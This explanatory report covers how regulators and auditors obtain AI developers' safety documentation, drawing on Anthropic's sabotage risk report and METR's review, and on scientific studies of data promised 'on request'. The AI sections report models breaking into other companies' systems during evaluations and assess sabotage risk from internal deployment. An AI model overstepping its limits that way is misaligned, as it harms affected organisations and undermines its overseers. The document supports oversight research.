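# How overseers obtain AI developers' safety documentation

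## What safety documentation is and how overseers come to see it

Safety documentation is the records in which an AI developer describes how dangerous its models might be and how well its safeguards work. These range from policies on a company website to raw test output, and the companies hold most of them themselves. An overseer is anyone with a recognised role in checking a developer: a regulator, prosecutor, legislature, court or appointed auditor. Overseers see what the company publishes, what the law requires it to submit, and what it hands over on request.

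Lawmakers made access to safety documentation a practical question in 2025. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The two state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Before California legislated, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had found systemic opacity in key areas of the industry and advised the state to "trust but verify." But amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so checking a developer in California mostly means reading the developer's own documents.

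### A footnote about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, when working inside an organisation, will tamper with systems or decisions there in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rates this risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic bases part of its argument on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reasons that Opus 4.5 had been in wide use without showing warning signs and that the new model differs from it only moderately, so experience with the old model is a fair guide to the new one. Where the document addresses how the two models differ, a footnote reads, "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection."

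A regulator who wanted the missing words could see where they were cut, because Anthropic marks its redactions. Anthropic also says that an internal stress-testing team, its technical staff more broadly, and some external reviewers can see the full text. It is less clear whether Anthropic must keep that text. According to Glassman's *California's SB 53*, the law lets a developer cut trade secrets and security information from its disclosures, but the developer must explain the cut and keep the missing passage for at least five years. The sabotage report, however, grew out of a voluntary policy. The current version of that policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents, and a lawyer could argue that the five-year rule never applied to this footnote.

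Even if Anthropic keeps a passage, the regulator would still need a legal power to demand it or, failing that, Anthropic's consent to see it. The regulator would then have to judge whether Anthropic had handed over everything.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's unredacted report with the company's consent. It also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists five redacted passages, four cut for intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

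METR also found a weakness in the argument from continuity between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told METR in private correspondence how scale and training had changed between the two models. From this and some very uncertain measurements of its own, METR concluded that the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue and agreed with the overall rating. A regulator who had succeeded in obtaining the five passages might still have missed this issue.

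### Four layers of documentation

The most general document a developer writes is its safety framework, a public document that sets out how it measures and limits severe risks. Anthropic has two. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to meet SB 53, covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. The changelog of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, so an overseer checking whether the company kept its rules first has to establish which version applied at the time. Changes in wording can also affect which systems a rule covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to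 cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

A model report covers the risks and tests of a single model. Developers usually publish it as a system card when they release the model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can also serve as the transparency report that California law requires. A sabotage report is a more specialised type of model report. Developers hold the full text and publish an edited version.

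Periodic risk reports assess a developer's models as of a certain date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted version. The report also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight functions in the company's governance. Anthropic redacts the public version for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. In the first report, from February 2026, it withheld an entire appendix, including the title. Separately, SB 53 requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Charnock, Mehta Moreno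 and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

All of these are based on underlying records: test logs, full results, transcripts, survey answers, internal assessments and decision papers. Often only the developer holds these records. They are also enormous. When Anthropic (2026) searched for evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, it eventually covered roughly 481 million transcripts.

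A published report can omit details in the underlying records that would change an overseer's assessment. For example, Anthropic asked a model to score each of its training environments for incentives to seek power, and reported low scores everywhere except in "a small minority of environments where the grader failed to run". METR learned in correspondence that the minority was 4% and that staff had given those environments a basic check by hand. METR had counted the thin information as a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after seeing more of the results. Here the records made Anthropic's case look better, but an overseer with only the published sentence could not have known whether they would help or hurt it.

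### Four arrangements for access

A document in any layer can stand in one of four positions towards an overseer.

A developer may publish its safety documentation, in which case regulators, researchers and competitors all read the same text. Developers redact the published text partly because competitors will read it.

A filing rule requires a developer to send safety documentation to an authority without being asked. The authority does not necessarily publish what it receives. California, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records act, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

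Overseers may get safety documentation through an access-on-request rule, under which developers hand it over only when asked. A federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and even model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kwon and Casper point out that the regulators must already know which companies to investigate.

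A retention rule only requires the developer to keep a document for a set time, and gives nobody outside the company a right to read it. Taken by itself, SB 53's requirement to keep redacted passages for five years is a retention rule.

A single law can combine these arrangements, as SB 53 does. So can a single document, for example when its main text is public but the company keeps the redacted passages in its archive. Developers can also grant access that no rule requires. METR saw the unredacted sabotage report on request, but nothing in the account of its access suggests that it could have insisted on seeing it.

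### Six conditions for reaching a document

An overseer gets a usable document only if six conditions hold: someone created it, it still exists, the overseer knows about it, the overseer can demand it, it arrives in time to matter, and it arrives complete. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones have held, the chance of getting a usable document is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a system can fail about half the time even when every part works fairly well.

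Recent cases illustrate the links. Most come from Anthropic, partly because it has published more about its own lapses than its rivals have.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there. The software flag that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the entries a reviewer would normally consult did not exist. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because the raw transcripts survived. It ran another model over every human turn, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read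 the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Even the developer that holds a record may not know it exists. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other companies' systems. Its first scan of the transcripts had missed a set with internet access, which staff noticed only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. No regulator could have asked for the record of that incident specifically, but a request for all the transcripts brought it to light.

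Not every overseer can demand documentation. On 10 August 2026, a group of members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the three incidents and noted that the company had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Such a letter is a request, and the recipient decides how much to answer. In a follow-up letter, the members listed the information they still lacked, including the period, models and types of evaluation behind the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). An overseer may also have a power and not use it. Anthropic's trust can require an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when the August 2026 report appeared.

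Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR delivered its review, and METR counted those uneventful weeks as part of its evidence. With a more dangerous model, the same delay would have left the public exposed during the review. Reports can also be incomplete, as the August report is in omitting one incident. Anthropic had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal files and asked it to review the draft. Mythos 5 ranked the omitted incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend.

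The four arrangements address different obstacles to overseers seeing a document. Retention only helps a record survive. A right of access on request lets the overseer demand documents, but the overseer must still work out what to demand and when. Filing does more, because the authority learns of the document by receiving it and then has its own copy. None of the four ensures that a record exists unless the law also requires the developer to write it.

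### Information asymmetry

Much of the difficulty comes from information asymmetry, where one side knows facts that the other needs and cannot find out alone. An AI model used only inside the company that built it is a clear example. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders can learn about a public model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports. Model 2 had no outside users to provide such information, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to mention it.

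Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Under New York's registration requirement, the state learns which developers exist but not what systems they run internally, and both state laws call for summaries of risk, where a sceptical reader would want the evaluation data. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also report, among other things, how long internal models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers would give summaries to the public and the sensitive detail to regulators. These reports would help overseers ask better questions, but checking whether the answers are true is harder and may require more than documents.

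### Why scientific data sharing is informative

So far, AI offers only a handful of cases, too few to show how often developers keep a promise of access when someone asks. Science offers many more. Journals commonly ask authors for a data availability statement, which says whether and how others can get the data behind a paper. These statements often say that the data are available on request. Researchers have tested thousands of these promises by writing to the authors and recording what came back.

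Such an author is in a similar position to a developer under a weak access-on-request rule. The author often holds the only copy of the data, has agreed in writing to share it, and loses little by not replying. The experiments can also distinguish between failures that look the same from outside, such as losing the files, ignoring the message or sending only part of the data. The comparison can show how reliable an unenforced written promise is and at which step requests tend to fail, but not how a company will respond to a regulator with legal powers. A scientist who ignores a stranger's email risks no fine and seldom has trade secrets as valuable as a company's.

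## What happens when researchers ask for data promised on request

Researchers who test these promises usually send each author one or two reminders, then count the replies and the data sets they receive. Some also open the files to check whether the data can be analysed. Each step has its own success rate, so a summary that quotes only one can be very misleading.

### From 1,792 promises to 118 usable data sets

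Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, started with every article that BioMed Central, a publisher of open-access journals, published in January 2019. BioMed Central requires a data availability statement, and 3,416 of the articles had one. In 42% of these, the authors offered the data on "reasonable request", while in only 11% they pointed to a repository that already held the data. Other authors offered the data on a condition, such as the permission of a licence holder. Including these conditional offers, the authors had offered data on request in 1,792 articles.

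Between January and May 2021, about two years after publication, he emailed the corresponding author of every one and sent a single reminder to those who did not answer. He expected most of them to share. The arithmetic went as follows:

- 77 emails bounced and 1,461 brought no answer, so 1,792 − 77 − 1,461 = 254 authors replied, or 14.2%.
- 123 of the 254 sent data, and 123 / 1,792 = 6.9%.
- Five of the 123 sent PDF or Word files that he could not reanalyse. That left 118 usable data sets, and 118 / 1,792 = 6.6%.

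The delivery rate rises to 7.2% if bounced emails are excluded, and to 48% if only authors who replied are counted. The lowest figure, which includes bounced emails, matters most to somebody who needs the data, because they get nothing whether the address is dead or the author refuses.

The chance of success also varied widely between steps. An author had a 14% chance of replying, one who replied had a 48% chance of sending data, and data that arrived had a 96% chance of being usable. Most requests got no reply, so they failed before anyone discussed consent forms, ownership or file formats.

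### Authors with and without a promise

All 1,792 authors had promised to share their data, so this experiment cannot show whether a promise helps. An earlier experiment in Gabelica's thesis offers a rough comparison. He requested data from 619 clinical trials published in anaesthesiology journals, and received it for one of the 24 papers that had a data sharing statement (4.2%) and 23 of the 595 that did not (3.9%). Another author whose paper had a statement replied that the data were on their way but attached nothing, and did not answer when Gabelica asked for the attachment.

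Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, examined 875 articles from *Nature* and *Science* in nine disciplines and requested data for 310 that had important data missing or incomplete. They obtained the data in 42.3% of cases where the article said data were available on request and 38.3% of cases where it made no such statement, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.50).

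Hussey (2025), in *Data is not available upon request*, found the opposite tendency in 52 psychology articles that used the same test of implicit cognition. Authors shared data for 3 of the 18 articles that promised it (17%) and for 8 of the 31 with no statement (26%). With so few articles, the true rate for promised data could be anywhere from 4% to 41%. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports no contact with the trial team for any of the five trials that promised data, while authors sent data for 4 of 119 trials with no statement.

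These comparisons are too small to rule out a modest increase in sharing when researchers promise data, but a large increase looks unlikely. Many journals require a statement, so researchers may supply the standard wording without preparing to honour it. In Hussey's sample, the proportion of articles with a statement rose from zero in 2018 to 100% in 2022, with no matching rise in data sharing. One researcher named as the contact in a statement told Hussey that they had never had the data. Overseers should probably give just as little weight to an AI developer's promise of access if the promise was required and nobody has tested it.

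### What counts as a success

Researchers have defined "shared" differently, and the strictest definition requires that the raw data arrive. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, requested ten data sets from papers in two medical journals that required authors to share, and received one. Ten is a tiny sample, but it is enough to rule out a high rate of compliance. If authors shared half the time, the chance of receiving at most one data set would be (1 + 10) / 2^10, or about 1%.

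Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, applied the same test to 38 articles whose authors had said their data were available. Sixteen authors replied and six sent data. In an earlier result from the same journal, about 15 years before, 1 of 29 researchers had sent data.

In *Data sharing statements*, a more recent study of clinical journals, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) emailed 419 authors who had offered data on request. They asked only whether the authors were able and willing to share, and when they could do so, and didn't ask them to send anything. Of the 137 who replied, 43 were willing without stated conditions. The researchers write in their abstract that only 31% of the authors "ultimately provided access", but that figure is the 43 as a share of those who replied. The 43 make up about 10% of all 419, and how many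 of them would have delivered is unknown.

Besides the 43 willing authors, Archer and colleagues count 49 who would share once certain conditions were met, 26 who refused and 6 who opted out. These categories cover 124 replies, and the article's main text also gives no category for the other 13.

Researchers who say they will share data don't always send it. For 22 of the articles in Hussey's study, researchers said that they could and would share their data, but he obtained data from 14. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen, 2023) gives a combined count of authors who sent data and authors who said they were willing to. These made up 226 of the 1,634 authors, so at most 14% sent any data.

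In *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026) describe asking for less than raw data. They needed unpublished group results or clarifications for their meta-analyses of brain imaging, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They contacted authors whether or not they had promised to share anything. They received relevant information for 109 of 377 requests, but 19 of those answers only showed that a study did not qualify. The other 90, or 24% of all requests, provided material that they could include.

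| Researchers | What they asked for | Requests | Replied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica | Promised data, biomedicine | 1,792 | 14% | 7% sent data |
| Savage and Vickers | Raw data, two medical journals | 10 | 60% | 10% sent data |
| Rowhani-Farid and Barnett | Promised data, *BMJ* | 38 | 42% | 16% sent data |
| Tedersoo and colleagues | Key data, *Nature* and *Science* | 310 | 59% | 39% sent data |
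| Hussey | Raw data, psychology | 52 | 83% | 27% shared data; 17% where promised |
| Archer and colleagues | Willingness to share promised data, clinical medicine | 419 | 33% | 10% willing without conditions |
| Acciai and colleagues | Promised data, *PNAS* and *Nature* journals | 1,634 | 54% | 14% sent data or were willing |
| Müller and colleagues | Results and clarifications, brain imaging | 377 | 52% | 29% gave relevant information |

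Economists did better than most of these groups. Acciai and colleagues describe an experiment in which Krawczyk and Reuben sent 200 requests to economists who had offered readers supplementary material, such as alternative versions of a statistical model. Of the 200 requests, 64% got a reply and 44% got the material.

### Why the rates differ so much

Hussey cites a systematic review of 13 studies in which the share of data requests that succeeded ranged from 0% to 37%. The reviewers thought the studies' methods differed too much to average their results. Some results are above that range. Among the fields Tedersoo and colleagues examined, the highest success rate was 56%.

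How often researchers obtain data depends partly on the field. Tedersoo and colleagues used the same procedure and the same two journals throughout, but their success rate varied between 28% and 56% by discipline. Forestry tended to have the lowest rate, especially compared with microbiology. Foresters and ecologists were the most likely not to answer, while social scientists answered most often but were also especially likely to decline.

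The age of the paper matters too, partly because people lose old data. Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data for 56.0% of their requests about papers from 2010 to 2019 and 29.4% of those about papers from the decade before. They write that authors ignored 49.0% of requests about the newer papers and 28.9% of those about the older ones, but they evidently swapped these figures, since 56.0% and 49.0% add up to more than 100%. But age cannot explain Gabelica's low rate, because the papers he studied were only about two years old.

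He did put less effort into each request than some of the others. He wrote only to the corresponding author, unless that author named someone else, and did not look for a new address when an email bounced. Tedersoo and colleagues sent two reminders, searched for current addresses and tried other corresponding authors. Hussey contacted at least two authors of every article and received an answer for 83% of them, but obtained promised data in only 17% of cases. Persistence seems to help much more with getting replies than with getting data.

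Müller and colleagues sent a reminder to 118 authors who had not answered the first email, and 28 of them then replied. This and later reminders raised the overall reply rate from 44% to 52%. The odds of a reply were less than half as high when the request went to the email address printed in the paper as when it went to one found elsewhere. Many corresponding authors are junior researchers who soon move on, and they may no longer read email sent to their old addresses.

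The evidence is mixed on whether small requests succeed more often. The economists' results suggest that they do, but Müller and colleagues asked for less than raw data and did no better than many who wanted all of it. Even for a small request, somebody has to find an old result and may have to run a new analysis. When authors explained why they had nothing to give, most said that they no longer had the material or could not find it, sent the team to a colleague, or promised to look later and never did.

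The purpose of a request may also matter. Tedersoo and colleagues told authors that they wanted the data for a meta-study and specified the figure or table they needed. Gabelica was studying data sharing itself, and one author did not want to prepare all the data for researchers who had no interest in it. A *BMJ* author told Rowhani-Farid and Barnett that theirs was not a reasonable research question. Studies of data sharing may therefore understate what a colleague with a scientific use for the data would get. But overseers usually ask in order to check something, so their requests may seem more like those from researchers studying data sharing than like a colleague's.

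Nobody has varied all these factors in a single experiment, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap between 7% and 39% each explains.

### Whether it matters who asks

Acciai and colleagues tested how a requester's identity affects authors' willingness to share data. They invented prospective PhD students and sent requests in their names to authors who had clearly offered data on request. They randomly varied the student's country, the prestige of the university, and whether the name sounded Chinese or Anglo-Saxon, and male or female. They predicted that authors would be less willing to share with women, people with Chinese names, and people at Chinese or less prestigious universities.

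The results confirmed none of these four predictions, but authors who opened the emails were 7 percentage points less likely to answer a requester with a Chinese-sounding name. When the researchers looked at men and women separately, they found a disadvantage only for men, of 10 points for replies and 7 for willingness to share. They had not registered replies as an outcome in advance, and they chose the split by gender after seeing a hint of a gender difference in the data, so their evidence of bias is only suggestive. Prestige made no clear difference, and if anything authors were slightly more willing to share with a student from the less prestigious American university. Krawczyk and Reuben had also found negligible differences between requests from Columbia University and the University of Warsaw.

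A personal connection had a larger effect, at least on replies. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were nearly eight times as high when a member of their team knew the author, but knowing the author did not significantly raise their chance of obtaining the information. Hussey reanalysed the data of Tedersoo and colleagues and found that 50% of 12 requests to acquaintances succeeded, compared with 40% of 272 requests to strangers, though 12 requests are too few to show whether knowing the author helps.

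Savage and Vickers came closest to testing official authority. When four authors refused to share their data, Vickers wrote again, this time as a member of the editorial board of *PLoS ONE*. He reminded them that publishing in a PLoS journal required them to share, but he threatened no penalty. None of the four sent data. One replied that they were forbidden to pass the data on and would not have published there had they known of the rule.

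One experiment tested the wording of requests for analysis code instead of data. As the Chair of Quantitative Social Research's *Care to Share?* explains, researchers contacted 1,206 authors whose articles were based on a large European survey and varied three aspects of the wording. Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck concluded that sharing code remains the exception among social scientists, according to the Chair's *New Publication* (2023).

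### Silence

Silence is usually the most common way that authors fail to provide data. Gabelica received no reply to 82% of requests, and Tedersoo and colleagues received none to 41%. Silence is also the hardest outcome to interpret. Tedersoo and colleagues think most of the people who didn't reply were refusing but preferred not to say so in writing, and they note that the rate of silence differed strongly between fields. Müller and colleagues suspect that many requests go to abandoned addresses or get lost among other work.

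Acciai and colleagues used software that recorded which emails people opened. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 1,179 opened the message and 884 replied. Of the 750 who didn't reply, 455 had apparently never opened the email, so about 60% of them may never have seen the request. The researchers wrote from Gmail accounts, which may have made spam filters more likely to block the messages, and they kept the text generic so that only the requester's identity would vary. Some authors complained afterwards that the lack of detail had made them hesitate.

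An AI company with a legal department is much less likely to miss a letter from a regulator, so AI companies should fail to reply less often than scientists did. But a quarter of the authors who opened the emails asking for data also failed to answer, and a better address would not have changed that.

### Refusals and the reasons for them

Outright refusal is less common. Tedersoo and colleagues had 19% of their requests refused. When they asked 65 authors why, the main reasons were lack of time to search for the data (29%), loss of the data (28%), and privacy or legal concerns (23%). Legal concerns were much more prominent among the 26 clinical researchers who refused Archer and colleagues. Ten cited ethical or legal restrictions, four intellectual property and three confidentiality, while only two mentioned time or resources.

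Gabelica's list is longer and more varied. Fourteen authors said that their patients had not consented to sharing or that an ethics committee forbade it. Twelve no longer had access to the data, eleven did not want to take part, and six said that the data belonged to somebody else. Two asked for money, one thought an 8-gigabyte file was too large to send, and another asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" These counts are approximate, because the full list adds up to 134 answers from 131 people.

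Authors who refuse to share data tend to change their reasons when questioned. Four authors told Hussey that they could not share their data for ethical reasons, although they had promised in print to do so. When he offered to keep the data private and sign any necessary agreement, three of the four either said the data were lost or stopped replying. Tedersoo and colleagues offered to accept anonymised data but never received any from those who had objected. Another author told Savage and Vickers that he or she was too busy, then said it was too much work when they offered to wait.

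Some of the legal objections are surely real. Norwegian and Danish researchers in Gabelica's anaesthesiology sample cited national legislation, and patients who never agreed to data sharing have a fair claim to privacy. But the first reason a requester hears is weak evidence of the actual obstacle. An overseer can learn more by offering a way around it and seeing whether the developer still objects.

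### Conditions that appear after the request

Many authors respond to a request by setting conditions rather than sending the data or refusing. Half of the 16 who answered Rowhani-Farid and Barnett raised conditions or restrictions missing from their published statements. They wanted contracts with their institutions, a detailed plan for using the data, or possibly payment, and some would allow access only on their own university's premises. Of the 49 clinical researchers who attached conditions in the study by Archer and colleagues, 26 cited ethical or legal restrictions and 15 said the data were proprietary.

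Researchers who meet an author's conditions for sharing data may still not receive it. Thirty authors asked Gabelica for more information about his study. He answered them all, sometimes over several emails, and seven of them sent data. Another 22 wanted a confidentiality or data transfer agreement. Eight of those shared their data, while ten stopped replying after he had dealt with the paperwork. One author signed the agreement with him and then wrote that the ethics committee advised against sharing.

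However, when ten authors directed Gabelica to a web portal where he would have had to register and describe the variables he wanted, he did not apply. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett also skipped formal applications, and classed such data as "potentially available". A requester with more time would have obtained some of these data sets, so the delivery rates slightly underestimate what is possible.

Hussey took the formal route in four cases where authors had not answered, had stalled or had passed him on, and negotiated with the research data managers at their universities. Eight months after his first emails, three of these negotiations were still going on. The terms under discussion included signatures from the presidents of both universities and a rule that he could use the data only to repeat the analyses in the original articles. That rule would have prevented him from checking whether the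 results held up under a different method. A regulator who accepted the same restriction from an AI developer could check that the developer's calculations were correct, but could not use the data to test whether the developer had chosen the right ones.

### Deliveries that are of no use

Few of the data sets that arrived were unusable by the standards researchers applied. Gabelica rejected five of the 123 he received because of their format. He checked whether each file could be reanalysed and came with enough description, but did not try to reproduce the published results. A stricter test can find many more problems. Hussey cites a study in which the results of only 1 of 12 articles with open data and code could be reproduced exactly.

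Other authors replied helpfully but sent nothing new. One sent Gabelica supplementary materials that were already public, and another referred him to a supplementary file that did not contain the raw data. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett counted one clinical trial data set among their six successes, although it came without a key to its variables and they could not establish whether it matched the article.

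## Why records disappear and whether mandatory deposit helps

Even authors who want to help cannot send data that no longer exist. *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (Vines, Albert and colleagues, 2013) examined how a paper's age affects the survival of its data. The study covered 516 articles from odd-numbered years between 1991 and 2011, all of which applied the same statistical technique to body measurements of plants or animals. Biologists have taken such measurements in the same way for decades, which makes old and new papers easier to compare. In April 2013 the researchers emailed every author address they could find and sent one reminder.

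The researchers received 101 data sets. The data for another 20 papers still existed but were withheld, and the data for 37 had been lost or were on disks that were no longer readable. For the remaining 358 papers, more than two thirds of the sample, the researchers never learned whether the data existed.

Among the 158 papers whose authors gave a clear answer, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year since publication (95% confidence interval 10% to 21%). The data had survived for 97 of 113 papers from 2001 to 2011, but for only 24 of 45 papers from the 1990s. The odds of finding a working email address also fell, by 7% a year. But once a message reached a working address, a reply was as likely for old papers as for new ones.

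Some authors had lost their data for good, for example on a stolen computer. Others thought theirs might be in a parent's attic, or had them on a floppy disk they had no machine to read. They could have retrieved some of these data with hours or days of work, and Vines and colleagues suspect that more would have tried for an important medical or conservation project. Hussey's exchanges with authors suggest that loss can also be an excuse. That excuse is easier to believe for a 20-year-old paper, so the true rate of loss may be somewhat lower than the rate reported in the survey.

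### What a 17% fall in the odds means

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 75% chance therefore means odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1. A 17% annual fall multiplies the odds by 0.83 every year. Starting from a 75% chance that a record exists:

- After five years the odds are 3 × 0.83^5 = 1.18, and the chance is 1.18 / 2.18, or 54%.
- After ten years the odds are 3 × 0.83^10 = 0.47, and the chance is 0.47 / 1.47, or 32%.

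*Data Notes*, a 2026 proposal for a new type of article about biodiversity data, gives the result as a 17% annual fall in the probability, rather than the odds, that data are available. That fall in probability would leave only a 30% chance after five years and a 12% chance after ten.

The 75% in the example is invented, and companies store records differently from biologists. An AI developer with backups and paid administrators should lose fewer files by accident, but it may delete files on purpose to save space or reduce its legal exposure.

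Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, found that older data were much harder to recover in another field, research on how people and animals learn from each other. They searched online and wrote to authors for the data behind 560 papers, and recovered data for 167 (30%). The chance of recovering data halved with every 5.7 years of a paper's age and was below 1% for papers more than 23 years old. Data from experiments on people lasted longer, with a half-life of 9.6 years.

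These half-lives reflect every obstacle to getting the data, including dead addresses and unanswered requests, so they are not rates of loss. Both teams also compared old papers with new ones at a single time instead of following the same data for years, so some of the difference may come from better habits among recent authors.

Even data of public importance can be lost. According to *Data Notes*, researchers who tried to recover data sets from projects funded after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill could not recover 70% of them.

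### Data that somebody else keeps

Data that authors have already put online disappear much more slowly. *Measuring data rot* (Briney, 2024) tested 2,166 links to data from researchers at the California Institute of Technology, found that 5.4% no longer worked, and estimated the loss at 2.6% a year. Digital object identifiers, which are permanent labels that an archive can point to a new location when it moves a file, had failed in 1.7% of cases, compared with 5.9% for ordinary web addresses. Long-term losses could be higher, because about four fifths of the links came from articles published in 2020 or later and a working link may not lead to the right data.

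*Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE* (Federer, 2022) covers 8,503 links extracted from data availability statements published between 2014 and 2016. Software could retrieve 80% of the material, while earlier researchers who had to contact authors obtained 10% to 40%.

Data on researchers' own websites can disappear when the person who maintains the site leaves the group, so putting data online is not the same as depositing them with an independent archive. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, an audit of papers on the biology of ageing, describes an article whose analysis code was supposed to be on a website about a device that records how flies feed. The domain had expired, and visitors ended up on a page advertising lewd images. Nine articles referred to that site.

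### Recommending deposit and requiring it

In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines and colleagues (2013) compared 12 journals with different data archiving policies. They looked online for the data behind 229 papers from 2011 and 2012 that used the same genetics program. Four journals had no archiving policy, four recommended archiving or sharing, and four made archiving a condition of publication. Two of the last four also required a statement saying where the data were.

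In the journals that only recommended archiving, 10 of the 89 papers (11%) had their data online, which was not significantly better than in journals with no policy. More detailed instructions made little difference. *PLoS One* had more than 1,000 words of policy, and 11% of its papers had data online, compared with 7% at *BMC Evolutionary Biology*, which simply told authors that submitting a paper implied that they would make the data freely available. The journals with a mandate used one sentence to tell authors that they had to archive their data in order to publish.

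The odds of finding the data online were 17 times as high under the mandate alone as with no policy, and 974 times as high under the mandate and the statement together. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 98 to 9,699, so the effect is large but its size is very uncertain. Because the figure is a ratio of odds, it does not mean that 974 times as many papers had data online. If one paper in 50 had data online without a policy, for example, the share would rise to about 95%.

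The mandate probably caused most of the change. The four journals that adopted it had higher impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, and prestigious journals tended to have more data online anyway. But three of the four were about as prestigious in 2010, before the mandate, and none of their 27 eligible papers from that year had archived data.

The effect was smaller in a study of gene-expression data by Piwowar and Chapman, which Vines and colleagues cite. More than 50% of data sets were online at journals with a strong policy, just over 30% at those with a weak one and about 20% at those with none.

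Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, studied one journal, *Cognition*, which began requiring public data for articles submitted from March 2015. After the change, the share of articles stating that data were available rose from 25% (104 of 417) to 78% (136 of 174). The researchers also opened the files to check whether they were complete and understandable, and found that the share of all articles with reusable data rose from 6% to 49%.

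Sharing at *Cognition* was already increasing, so the researchers modelled the earlier trend separately and still found that the probability of a statement jumped by about half when the rule took effect. The jump could also have occurred because reluctant authors went to other journals. The researchers saw no sign of this, since regular authors kept publishing in *Cognition* and the number of articles grew, but they could not rule it out.

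*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, covers 600 papers from 62 journals in those fields. The team obtained data for 144 of the papers (24%) from their authors. In an exploratory comparison, the team found data for 16% of papers in journals with no requirement, 66% where the journal required both data and code, and 87.5% where it required only data. Data were available for every paper in journals that also checked the results before publication, but only two of the 62 journals did so in 2018.

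These percentages do not isolate the effect of the rules, because the fields differ so much. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one such requirement, compared with 7% of the other journals. Economists and political scientists may share more data for reasons unrelated to the rules.

### When a promise is enough to satisfy the rule

A journal can require authors to share data as a condition of publication and still let them postpone it. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) examined 37 clinical trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, both of which required authors to share their data. The researchers reasoned that an effective policy would produce data for more than 80% of trials, but they obtained usable data for 17 (46%).

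According to the published statements for 24 of the 37 trials, readers had to contact somebody by email or post. Naudet and colleagues never got an answer about seven trials. For two others, the researchers agreed to share their data and then stopped replying, and for six they refused. One team wanted £607 to prepare the data from its two trials, and another was still discussing conditions for its trial after seven months. The last two data sets arrived without enough information for a reanalysis. Nobody gave privacy as the reason for refusing.

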